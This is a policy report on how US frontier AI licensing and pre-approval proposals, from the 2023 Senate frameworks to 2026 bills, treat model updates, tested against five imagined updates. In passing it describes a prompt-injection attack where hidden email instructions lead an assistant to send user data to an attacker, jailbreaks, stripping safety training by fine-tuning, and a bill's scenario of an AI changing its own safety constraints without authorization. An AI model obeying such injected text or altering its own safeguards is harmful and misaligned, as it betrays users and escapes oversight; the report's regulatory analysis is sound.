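# How frontier AI licensing and pre-approval proposals treat model updates

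## What licensing, pre-approval and a model update mean

Frontier AI licensing proposals would require a company to get a government's permission before developing or releasing the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Many US bills set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, which are elementary steps of arithmetic such as multiplications. The idea comes from older industries. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by two dozen authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where a firm must get permission before it starts, report regularly and follow safety rules. They would reserve licensing for the riskiest AI work, and they warn that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

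A regulator approves a model as it stood at the time of testing, but the developer keeps retraining it, patching it and connecting it to other software. An update is any such change to a model, or to how the developer offers it, after approval or first release. A licensing law needs a rule for updates, and the proposals differ considerably on what it should be.

### Which kinds of permission can stop a release

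A developer licence covers a company's activities as a whole, much as a banking licence lets a bank lend without getting its supervisor's approval for each loan. A company needs the licence to release any model the law covers, and may then release new models as long as it meets the licence's conditions. The government can stop it from doing so only by enforcing those conditions or by suspending or revoking the licence.

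A model approval is a regulator's permission to train or release one particular model. If the regulator refuses, the company cannot proceed with that model, but its other models stay on the market. Pre-approval is the broader term for any rule that bars a model's release until a regulator has cleared it.

Anderljung and colleagues note in a footnote that a government could license "either the activity or the entity", and they see a case for licensing at two points, deployment and development. A deployment licence would resemble drug approval, since the developer would have to show that it met safety standards before wide release. A development licence would apply earlier, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies often use one internally well before the public does.

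A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would require both licensing and pre-approval. Companies would need authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, and each of those models would need approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A new federal agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summary gives no rule for a model that changes after approval.

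Registration requires much less of a company. The developer gives the government its name or the details of a model, and the official who receives them does not judge safety. A firm that fails to register may face a fine, but once it has registered, it can release the model whatever the risks. Anderljung and colleagues group registration with reporting duties, as a way for regulators to see what companies are building.

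In voluntary testing, a company lets government specialists examine a model before release. If they find something alarming, the company may decide to wait, but no law requires it to. Political pressure can partly substitute for law, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the federal testing scheme of 2026 a "de facto" licensing system. Testing becomes a real barrier once a statute makes release depend on it. S. 2938, a Senate bill, would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without meeting the bill's duties on developers, with a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to the text on congress.wiki.

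Some proposals require no clearance in advance but let the government intervene. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of 2026, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a developer's work if the Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill also creates licences, but these are for the independent organizations that would assess AI companies, and they don't hold back any model. The AI company Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a narrower power. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under powers like these, a developer can release a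 model without the consent that pre-approval requires, unless the government intervenes in time.

### US law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no enacted federal statute appears to require a licence or an approval for a frontier model. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on the development or use of AI (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). The law that President Trump signed on December 3 deals with permits for energy projects and the power supply of data centres (Neenan, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, 2026). The Sanders and Casar bill has not left committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as under revision by one of its two lead sponsors, perhaps without the other. Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that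 would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A voluntary federal scheme rests on a June 2026 executive order, which disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement (quoted in Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Colorado, California, New York and Texas have risk-based AI laws (Slaughter and May, 2026), and the administration's main attempts to override state laws have so far come without a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Crowell & Moring call the scope and timing of any new law uncertain because Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027 with a Republican still in the White House.

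### What can change after approval

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, the training program adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A developer can do more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning at any time after release, and each round produces a file that differs from the one the regulator examined.

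Other changes do not alter the weights. A developer can edit the system prompt, the instructions placed before every conversation that tell the model things like what role to play or which subjects to avoid. The developer can also give the model tools, which are outside programs it can call on, such as a search engine or a machine that runs the code it writes. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model with tools to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on what is in the toolbox. In one of their examples, a model given a calculator, a search engine and a few worked examples did much better than an unaided one. In another, adding a phrase like "Let's think step by step" to a question improved a model's answers. A regulator that looked only at the weights would have seen no change in either case.

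A developer can also change who holds the model. Most companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so they can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary. Releasing open weights means publishing the weights file, after which anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or train it further. Many companies also let customers fine-tune a model on their own data without holding the file, and an update rule that covers only changes made by the developer's engineers would miss those changes.

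An approval can also become inaccurate while the model stays the same, because users keep discovering what it can do. Anderljung and colleagues mention that years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. They recommend repeating the risk assessment whenever significant new information about a model's capabilities emerges. A law that covered only updates would not create a duty to monitor for such information.

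### Five ways to treat an update

The proposals draw on five treatments, alone or together.

- Fresh approval: the changed model counts as a new one, and the company must wait for the regulator's consent before releasing it.
- Notice: the company tells the regulator about the change but does not need consent. Some versions add a waiting period, a fixed time that must pass between the notice and the release.
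- A materiality test: the law describes how big a change has to be before any duty applies, and the company may make smaller changes freely. Several bills call a change that passes the test a "substantial modification", and each defines it differently.
- A pre-agreed change class: the company describes a type of change in advance, with the tests that every change of that type must pass. Once the regulator has cleared the description, the company can make such changes without asking again.
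- A delegated decision: the regulator lets the company's own staff, or a private body, decide on its behalf, and supervises how they go about it.

A materiality test separates changes that matter from those that don't, but the law must still specify whether a material change requires notice or fresh approval. The developer will nearly always be the first to apply the test, because it knows what it changed before anyone else does. A law that looks strict may therefore depend in practice on a company's reading of one definition, unless the regulator can independently detect changes that the company classed as minor.

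### An imagined model and its five test updates

Suppose a regulator has approved a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. That is 50% above the usual threshold of 10^26, which the FRONTIER Act also uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At the time of approval, the developer runs the model only on its own servers, with one system prompt and no tools. It then wants to make five changes, of which only the first two alter the weights.

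1. Fine-tuning that closes a newly found jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Every day of review leaves the hole open, which is the best argument for letting the company act at once. On the other side, the repair changes the same weights that the regulator tested, and training meant to fix one behaviour can disturb others.

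2. A further 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning that raise the model's skill at cyberattack and cyberdefence. The total goes up by about 13 percent, to 1.7 × 10^26. Counted as a separate training run, the new work comes to a fifth of the 10^26 line and might escape a law that looks at runs one by one. Adding it to the earlier training doesn't help much either, because the model was over the line already. Only a test of what the model can do would show why this update matters.

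3. Web access and code execution, with unchanged weights. The file is identical to the approved one, byte for byte, yet the model can now look things up, run programs and act on other people's systems. It also becomes open to a new kind of attack. Anderljung and colleagues describe an email assistant that reads a message with instructions hidden in it and sends the user's data to the attacker, and web pages can carry hidden instructions just as well.

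4. Publication of the weights. Nothing about the model changes on the day, but the developer can no longer patch it for everyone, watch how people use it or take it back. Meta's LLaMA shows how quickly control can go. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms, as Anderljung and colleagues recount. Researchers at Stanford then fine-tuned LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600. They took their model offline over cost and safety concerns, though the code for replicating it stayed public. A regulator that revokes an approval after publication cannot recall the copies.

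5. A new system prompt. The developer can write one in minutes and reverse it just as fast, and most edits concern tone or formatting. A few could matter, such as a line telling the model to answer security questions more fully. If every edit needed fresh approval, the regulator would spend much of its time on punctuation, while a blanket exemption would let through the occasional edit that undoes a safeguard on which the approval depended.

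## Licensing the company or approving each model

Whether a regulator reviews any of the five test updates depends first on what the government has licensed. If it has licensed the company, the company has standing duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, guarding the weights and reporting accidents. The licence already covers retraining a model, so retraining does not itself trigger any regulatory procedure, though the regulator may ask later whether the company tested the result properly.

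When a regulator approves individual models, someone must decide after each change whether the result is still the approved model. If it isn't, the company can't offer it without a new approval, and customers stay on the old version during the review. Aviation law uses both kinds of permission, one for the aircraft design and another for the airline. The people who first proposed AI licensing were often unclear about which kind they wanted.

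### Updates in the early licensing proposals

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested "licensing and testing requirements" for developing or releasing any model above a set capability threshold in his opening statement to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, according to the rush transcript by Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*. He also suggested "licensing or registration requirements", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. This second version is considerably looser, since registration would not hold back any model.

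Senator John Kennedy then asked the witnesses for specifics. Altman wanted an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. An "effort" might be a company, a project or a single training run. His other two suggestions were clearly about models. He wanted "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", and audits by outside experts to confirm that the model met the safety thresholds. He did not explain in any of these answers what should happen if a model changes after passing its tests.

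Altman came closest when Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems the law should cover. He said the easiest line would be an amount of computing power, though it "could go up or down as we discover more efficient algorithms". He preferred a list of capabilities, such as helping to create novel biological agents. With such a list, an update that gave a model one of the listed abilities would bring it under the licensing regime, whatever the developer called the update.

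Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside him, had a change of this kind in mind. OpenAI had recently introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside software. Marcus said that within weeks they had led other people to build Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gives a model access to the internet and source code. He wanted an outside agency to be satisfied about the cybersecurity risks before anyone released such a product. More generally, he proposed a safety review before wide deployment, like the one for drugs, followed by monitoring by an agency with "authority to call things back". This case is close to the third test update, except that OpenAI hadn't made Auto-GPT, so a licence held by OpenAI would not have bound its developers.

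Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the hearing, included licensing in their own framework later that year. Altman's emphasis had shifted by his next appearance before Congress, in May 2025, when he warned against ill-considered rules that would leave American AI "slowed down", as Fortune (2025) reported. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write state laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law, override the states, and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

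In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described a more detailed version of deployment licensing. A developer would need a licence "to widely deploy a new frontier AI model", which the regulator would grant and sustain if the developer showed that it met the safety standards. The passage on licensing doesn't explain when a changed model counts as new. The word "sustain" suggests that supervision would continue after release, so most of what they say about updates is in the safety standards.

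Those standards would have developers repeat a light version of the risk assessment at regular intervals, for example every three months, and before "large updates", a term that, according to a footnote, "would need to be defined more precisely". If the new assessment puts the model in a different risk category, the developer should promptly change the restrictions on its use. The developer should also keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice. Outside experts should have a chance to examine "proposed changes to the model and its context" before the developer makes them. The word "context" could extend this review to tools and system prompts as well as weights. But none of these standards requires the regulator's consent to an update, so the developer makes the decision after assessing the change, perhaps with outside help.

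According to its *Model Legislation* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy organization in Washington, drafted a complete bill in April 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It invited congressional offices to use all or part of the text. The bill would sort AI systems into four levels of concern. According to *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a section-by-section commentary, low-concern systems face no restrictions, medium-concern systems "must be checked monthly for capability gains", and high-concern systems need permits and various countermeasures.

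The monthly check avoids having to define an update. It would detect a gain in ability from retraining, a new tool or a trick that users had found, even if the developer hadn't declared a change. A system that had gained enough would presumably move up a level and need a permit. It is less clear what changes a permit holder may then make to its system. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) lists six key provisions, including hardware monitoring and emergency powers, and none of them covers changes to a permitted system. The bill also includes rulemaking powers, so the new agency could have written a rule on such changes later.

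### The case for regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest argument for focusing on the company. It proposes that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers, whatever the technical details of their models. Its sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. The paper leaves open what the covered companies would have to do, which could range from publishing information to the site-specific operating licences and constant inspection that apply to nuclear plants. A developer licence is therefore one possible regime, and the paper doesn't endorse it over the others.

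On updates, they ask, "But what counts as a new model?" Developers make models by fine-tuning and combining existing ones, or by connecting them to other software. A strict legal definition of "new" will require full disclosures for every small tweak. A definition based on general criteria may miss the changes that matter, because nobody is sure which technical features produce the danger.

Under their alternative, a covered developer would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any "major decision" likely to substantially increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm, whether it described the decision as a new model, a change to an old one or a new training method. They write that under such a regime "nothing of legal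 significance turns on drawing the boundaries between different models".

That claim is right but incomplete. A materiality test remains, because someone still has to decide whether a decision is "major" and a gain "substantial", and the company will make that judgment first. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that capabilities and risks would still be hard to measure. The improvement is that people would at least be arguing about safety, such as whether a model has become better at attacking computer networks, rather than about whether version 4.1 is a "new model", which may have nothing to do with safety.

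They also point to dangers that no examination of a model would reveal. A company might guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. Poor vetting might let in an employee who sabotages the company's safety systems, or the company might quietly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such failures. Their most instructive example is a developer with two models. One is a highly capable autonomous agent with no knowledge of dangerous, non-public biological data. The other is much weaker but has some of that knowledge. Each might pass an accurate review of its own, but serious risk could still arise when the company lets them work together.

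Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers to explain when it is better to regulate the company than the product. Little that a drug maker does after shipping a pill can make that pill more dangerous, but a bank's financial products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. A model running on the developer's servers is closer to the bank's products, since its safety depends on monitoring, security and constant repair.

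They also argue that rules triggered by a model's characteristics go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Models of this type also do better with more computing time per question, so a developer can raise a model's performance by changing a setting, without any further training that would count towards a threshold.

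Measuring the computing power used in training has also become harder. When legislators first adopted compute thresholds, people assumed that pre-training took about 99 percent of the total. By 2025, according to industry observers whom Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, later stages took 10 to 20 percent, and many expected the share to rise. It is also unclear whether the total should include computing power used to generate artificial training data or spent on a run that failed and had to restart, and whether all use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning during use. States could answer these questions differently, so the law could cover a model in one state but not in another, and companies would have a reason to keep each model just under the threshold.

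Altman's preferred trigger, a list of dangerous capabilities, would give companies a reason not to look for those capabilities, since finding one would bring them under regulation. Spending is easier to verify and changes more slowly than model design, but a developer could manipulate it by splitting its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, the split would be obvious. They admit they have no very good answer to dangerous capabilities spreading to smaller firms below the spending threshold.

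### What a company-wide licence can miss

One objection to licensing the company is that it can then release a dangerous change before anyone in government has heard of it. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, the company would have to disclose a major decision, but disclosure doesn't stop a release unless the law also makes the company wait. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish in general terms between enforcement by a supervisor, which penalizes a breach after it happens, and a licence to deploy a given model, which is meant to prevent one. They add that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and stay hidden without intensive testing. Even a careful developer may therefore be wrong about its own update. Marcus made the same case to the Senate, saying that if a company is going to introduce something to a hundred million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it".

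The threat of losing a company-wide licence is a limited deterrent. Altman agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the agency should be able to revoke licences, but revoking a company-wide one would shut down all of the company's covered models, including the safe ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine hundreds of millions of people and many public agencies relying on frontier systems. A regulator would hesitate to cause that much disruption over one bad update, and the company would know it. Fines and narrower orders would be more credible threats, though they too would usually come after the release.

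Model approval stops a dangerous change only if the change counts as a new model. The strength of the reply to Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore depends on the approval's update rule.

Several proposals combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe one in which a company comes under the law because of a model it trained, but its duties then cover everything it does. For example, the law could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations or $100 million worth of computing. The company couldn't then escape its duties by arguing that a later update fell below the threshold. They call this a sensible intermediate step, although the threshold would still go out of date.

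The Center for AI Policy did the reverse in its second model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which uses spending to determine which companies are covered but requires a permit for each of their systems. Developers that spend less than $1 billion on training would be exempt. The others would need independent auditors to certify their safeguards, and a new federal office could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit (Center for AI Policy, 2025). This keeps a veto over each release while limiting the work to a handful of firms. The announcement includes no rule for systems that change after receiving a permit.

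The Great American AI Act, a 2026 House draft, would require developers to disclose information rather than obtain permits. They would publish safety reports before deploying new frontier models and undergo audits by government-licensed private assessors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI describes the company-level duties as similar to those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Auditors examining the whole company could find a significant change that it never reported as a new model, though probably after release, because an audit does not require the company to delay release.

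American practice in 2026 combines oversight of companies with oversight of individual models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that state bills are converging on requiring developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a written plan for managing severe risks. Federal intervention happens model by model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asserts that the Trump administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for such models in August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a retrained version of a cleared model would need a new review.

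### The five test updates under each design

If neither design had a materiality test, a pure developer licence would require the company to assess risks, protect its weights and report accidents, but not to seek permission before a release. A pure model approval would require new consent for any change to what the regulator approved. The proposals rarely specify whether that approval covers only the weights file or also the system prompt, tools and form of access that customers get with the model.

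| Test update | Developer licence | Approval of the weights file | Approval of the model as offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jailbreak repair | Company tests the repair and releases it at once | Company waits | Company waits |
| 2. Extra training in cyber skills | Company releases it if its own assessment allows | Company waits | Company waits |
| 3. Web access and code execution | Company's own assessment decides | No review, because the file is the same | Company waits |
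| 4. Publication of the weights | Company may publish unless a licence condition forbids it | No review, because the file is the same | Company waits |
| 5. New system prompt | Company edits freely | No review, because the file is the same | Company waits, even over a comma |

Requiring approval of the weights file gives the oddest results. It delays the jailbreak repair, the update for which delay does the most harm, but lets the developer publish the weights, which nobody can undo. Requiring approval of the model as offered covers all five updates, but the regulator couldn't keep up for long. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release. Even if the regulator needed only a week for each update, a company that edits its system prompt every few days would always have a change waiting. The regulator would soon have to exempt small changes,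 and would then need the materiality test that the pure design leaves out.

The developer licence works best for the jailbreak repair and worst for the extra cyber training, because there the regulator depends on the company to notice how much the model has improved and to respond sensibly. If the company misjudges the improvement and routine assessments are quarterly, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest, the mistake could go uncorrected for almost three months.

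Publishing a model's weights creates another problem for company licensing, because the people who then modify the model hold no licence that a regulator could threaten to revoke. Most would also spend far less than the $1 billion a year at which Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would apply to them. Even a legislator who generally prefers to license companies would therefore have good reason to require developers to get specific approval before publishing weights.

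## What US Senate frameworks of 2023 to 2025 say about updates

Between September 2023 and September 2025, bipartisan groups of senators wrote two outlines for a frontier AI law and then two full bills. Both outlines would have required licences. The 2024 bill replaced the licence with a notice and a possible veto, and the 2025 bill would mainly require companies to supply information. Congress has enacted none of them. None of the four has a clause on what a developer must do when it changes a model already in use, so readers have to infer the answer from definitions and terms such as "maintaining", "fine-tunes" and "substantially modifies".

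### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced their outline on September 8, 2023, nearly four months after the hearing at which Altman and Marcus testified. Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*.

The outline published by Senator Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with GPT-4 as the example, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It has no compute threshold. These companies would register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence from it. To hold the licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. It would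 also have to register information about its models.

The senators set no deadline for the body's decisions and wrote nothing about modification, renewal or revocation. The word "maintaining" is the most relevant to updates. A company that must maintain a testing programme has to keep it running after receiving a licence, so a retrained model would presumably go through the same programme before release. The word also implies that the body could withdraw a licence if a programme lapsed, though the outline doesn't include that power.

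The licensing body could audit "companies seeking licenses", which literally means only applicants. A company updates an approved model after it has its licence, so the body would have no express right to audit it again unless licences expired and had to be renewed. This may just be loose wording in a short document, but a bill based on it would have needed to make clear whether the body could also audit licence holders.

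It is also not quite certain whether the senators meant to license firms or software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discusses the framework in terms of licensing firms, but in the same passage quotes its own director's testimony about an agency "to license AI software". The outline fits firms better, because companies would register and the conditions describe company programmes. But companies would also have to register information about models, so a stricter version could require a developer to amend the entry, or make a new one, each time a model changed. The senators also left the bill to settle whether the developer would have to do so before release.

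### The Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework, April 2024

Seven months later, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group an outline for licensing each model before release. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, reproduces the text as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). The framework covers models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

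A developer would notify the regulator when developing such a model and "prior to initiating training runs". Before releasing the model, the developer would need to have it evaluated and obtain a licence. The evaluators would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The senators gave Congress four options for the regulator: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or an interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. They proposed no deadline for licensing decisions.

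The framework does not mention modifying a licensed model, or renewing or revoking a licence. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, promises safeguards "reevaluated on a recurring basis", meaning the rules for the whole industry. The regulator would revise these rules as threats and technology changed, but a licensed developer would not have to resubmit its model.

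The duty to give notice before "training runs" might apply to updates. Fine-tuning is a training run in the usual technical sense, so on a literal reading the developer would have to give notice of both the jailbreak repair and the extra cyber training. But the same sentence refers to "developing a frontier model", which suggests that the senators meant the enormous runs that create one. If so, the developer of a licensed model could retrain it without giving notice, unless the result counted as a new model and needed its own licence.

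The framework is much clearer about changes in who can access a model. Licences would come in tiers, so a low-risk model could get a licence for open-source release, while a riskier one might get a licence only for vetted customers or limited public use. A developer licensed for vetted customers would therefore need a different licence before publishing the weights, even if the weights hadn't changed. The senators didn't describe how a developer would move between tiers, but the tiers would have little effect if it could do so without permission.

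The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with losing control of advanced AI, thought the evaluation would be too narrow. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) urged the senators to cover systems that are hard to control even when well-meaning people use them. This objection matters for the third test update because web access and code execution could let a model do far more on its own without making it any more useful to someone building a weapon or attacking a network. Even if the developer had to apply for a new licence, the evaluators would have no grounds to refuse one.

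### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024

On December 19, 2024, the same four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). The bill is based on the framework but drops the licence, its tiers and the notice before training. It would require anyone seeking to deploy a covered model to first test it with an evaluation designed by the government, then send the results and a written notice to a new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Its definition of a covered model is close to the framework's, with the same 10^26 threshold.

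The Under Secretary in charge of the office could then choose whether to open a review. Any review would have to end within 90 days after the office accepted the notice, and the developer would hear the result within five more days. If the review found that the developer had done too little about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, the Under Secretary could prohibit deployment. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, each with a 90-day limit. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison.

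*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, calls the evaluation a "take-home test" and promises a "presumption of approval". The bill would let a model go on sale unless an official refused, whereas the framework would have kept it off the market until an official approved it.

The bill doesn't make clear whether the developer must wait for the review. It refers to a "pre-deployment review", which would serve little purpose if the developer could release the model before the review finished. But the express ban covers only a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited, and no clause requires the developer to wait in the meantime. A court might read a waiting period into the bill. The Commerce Secretary could also create one, because the bill allows regulations on timelines.

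The bill defines a developer as a person who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" a covered model. It sets no minimum amount of training, so even an afternoon of fine-tuning would make someone a developer. Developers would have to follow government standards on cybersecurity and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), including during any later fine-tuning.

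The evaluation and the notice depend on whether a person is "seeking to deploy" a covered model. On a strict reading, a fine-tuned version is a covered model that nobody has yet deployed, so it needs a new evaluation and a new notice. The government's evaluation may examine a model's weights and the types of data used to train it, and fine-tuning can change both. On a looser reading, the company has already deployed the model and is now maintaining it, so it needs neither. The bill has no materiality test for applying the strict reading to big changes and the looser one to small changes.

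Whether updates need notice determines whether the office can review a model again. The Under Secretary can prohibit a model only after a review, and a review can begin only after the developer gives notice or asks for a prohibition to be reconsidered. The bill has no renewal clause and no separate power to revoke. If updates need no notice, the office can no longer prohibit the model after the first 90 days, however much cyber capability the developer adds later. If every update needs notice, the office can review each one, but it will receive a notice and test results for every patch.

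AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill as defunct. The senators introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, and Romney called it a "starting point for discussion".

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their own bill, without licensing, on September 29, 2025, two years after their framework. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up an evaluation programme. Developers of covered systems would have to participate and to supply material such as code, training data and weights "on request". Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these two duties. Breaching the duties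 or deploying unlawfully would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The programme would test systems and give each developer a formal report on the risks, but the bill contains no safety criteria, and no result would count as a failure. Several press accounts nevertheless described it as an approval system. Reason (2025) wrote of "testing and approval". Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model would have to meet "the bill's required safety criteria", and that developers without "government clearance" would pay the fine. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* is closer to the text, reporting that developers must take part and answer requests, and that their systems stay "sidelined" until they comply. The sponsors described the bill as a transparency measure. *Hawley, Blumenthal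 Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, says developers would submit product information to the department before deployment.

The bill doesn't define "participate", so it's unclear whether developers must complete testing before release. If the word means joining the programme and answering requests, a company can release a model before or during testing. If it means completing the tests, every release has to wait for the Energy Department, which has no deadline to finish them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* takes the stricter view, that developers must submit their models for testing before they can market them. The bill's wording favours the looser view, because it directs the programme to "offer" testing, which would be an odd word for something every developer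 had to complete before release.

### Who "substantially modifies" a system

S. 2938 defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced AI system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The phrase "substantially modifies" determines only who has duties and does not set a rule for updates. The company that made the model is already a developer because it designed the system, so it gains nothing by arguing that an update was insubstantial.

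Under the bill, a firm that downloads published weights and retrains them would become a developer once its changes were substantial, and would then have to join the programme or face the daily fine. The bill gives no test for when changes are substantial, although the FRONTIER Act of 2026 does define "substantial modification". A test could measure the computing power spent on the change or the ability that the model gained. Someone who removed a model's safety training with a few hours of fine-tuning would probably escape a test based on computing power, but a test based on dangerous abilities might well catch them. S. 5616 avoids the problem by covering anyone who fine-tunes, but this also covers a great many harmless projects.

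Elsewhere, S. 2938 mentions modification only in describing what the programme should study. Its definition of artificial superintelligence includes AI that someone could "easily" modify to gain certain abilities, such as outperforming people at most tasks. One of its loss-of-control scenarios is a system that changes its own safety constraints without authorization. The department could therefore test how a model behaves after retraining, but the developer wouldn't have to act on the findings.

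### Whether each new version is a new deployment

The bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool" and deployment as an action to release, sell or "otherwise provide access to" an advanced system outside the developer's custody. The word "particular" suggests that a retrained model, which has its own weights file, is a different system from its predecessor, so releasing it would be a new deployment. But Hawley's press release refers to developers deploying "their new technology", which suits a new model better than a patch. On that reading, updates to a deployed system would count as maintenance.

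S. 2938 bars a person from deploying a system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)", which contains the two duties. The condition therefore applies to the developer rather than to each version of the system. A developer that has joined the programme and answered every request is in compliance on the day it releases an update, so it may release the update even if that counts as a new deployment. In this respect, the bill resembles a company-wide licence, although no official issues one.

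The Energy Department might be able to change this with a standing request. The bill doesn't limit the department to one request per system, so it could ask every developer to send the weights of each new version a week before release. A developer that released first would be out of compliance, so the bill would in effect require advance notice of updates. A company might reply that it need only supply material "necessary to carry out the program", and that minor patches aren't necessary. The two sides would then be arguing about which updates are material, without a definition to guide them.

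Refusing a request about one update, such as one for the new version's weights, might put a company in breach of the law for every covered model it offers. The ban would stop a non-complying developer from deploying any covered system, and the bill defines deployment to include providing access, which a company does every day for its existing customers. This is the closest the bill comes to a power of revocation, and it would apply to all the company's covered models, much like cancelling a company-wide licence.

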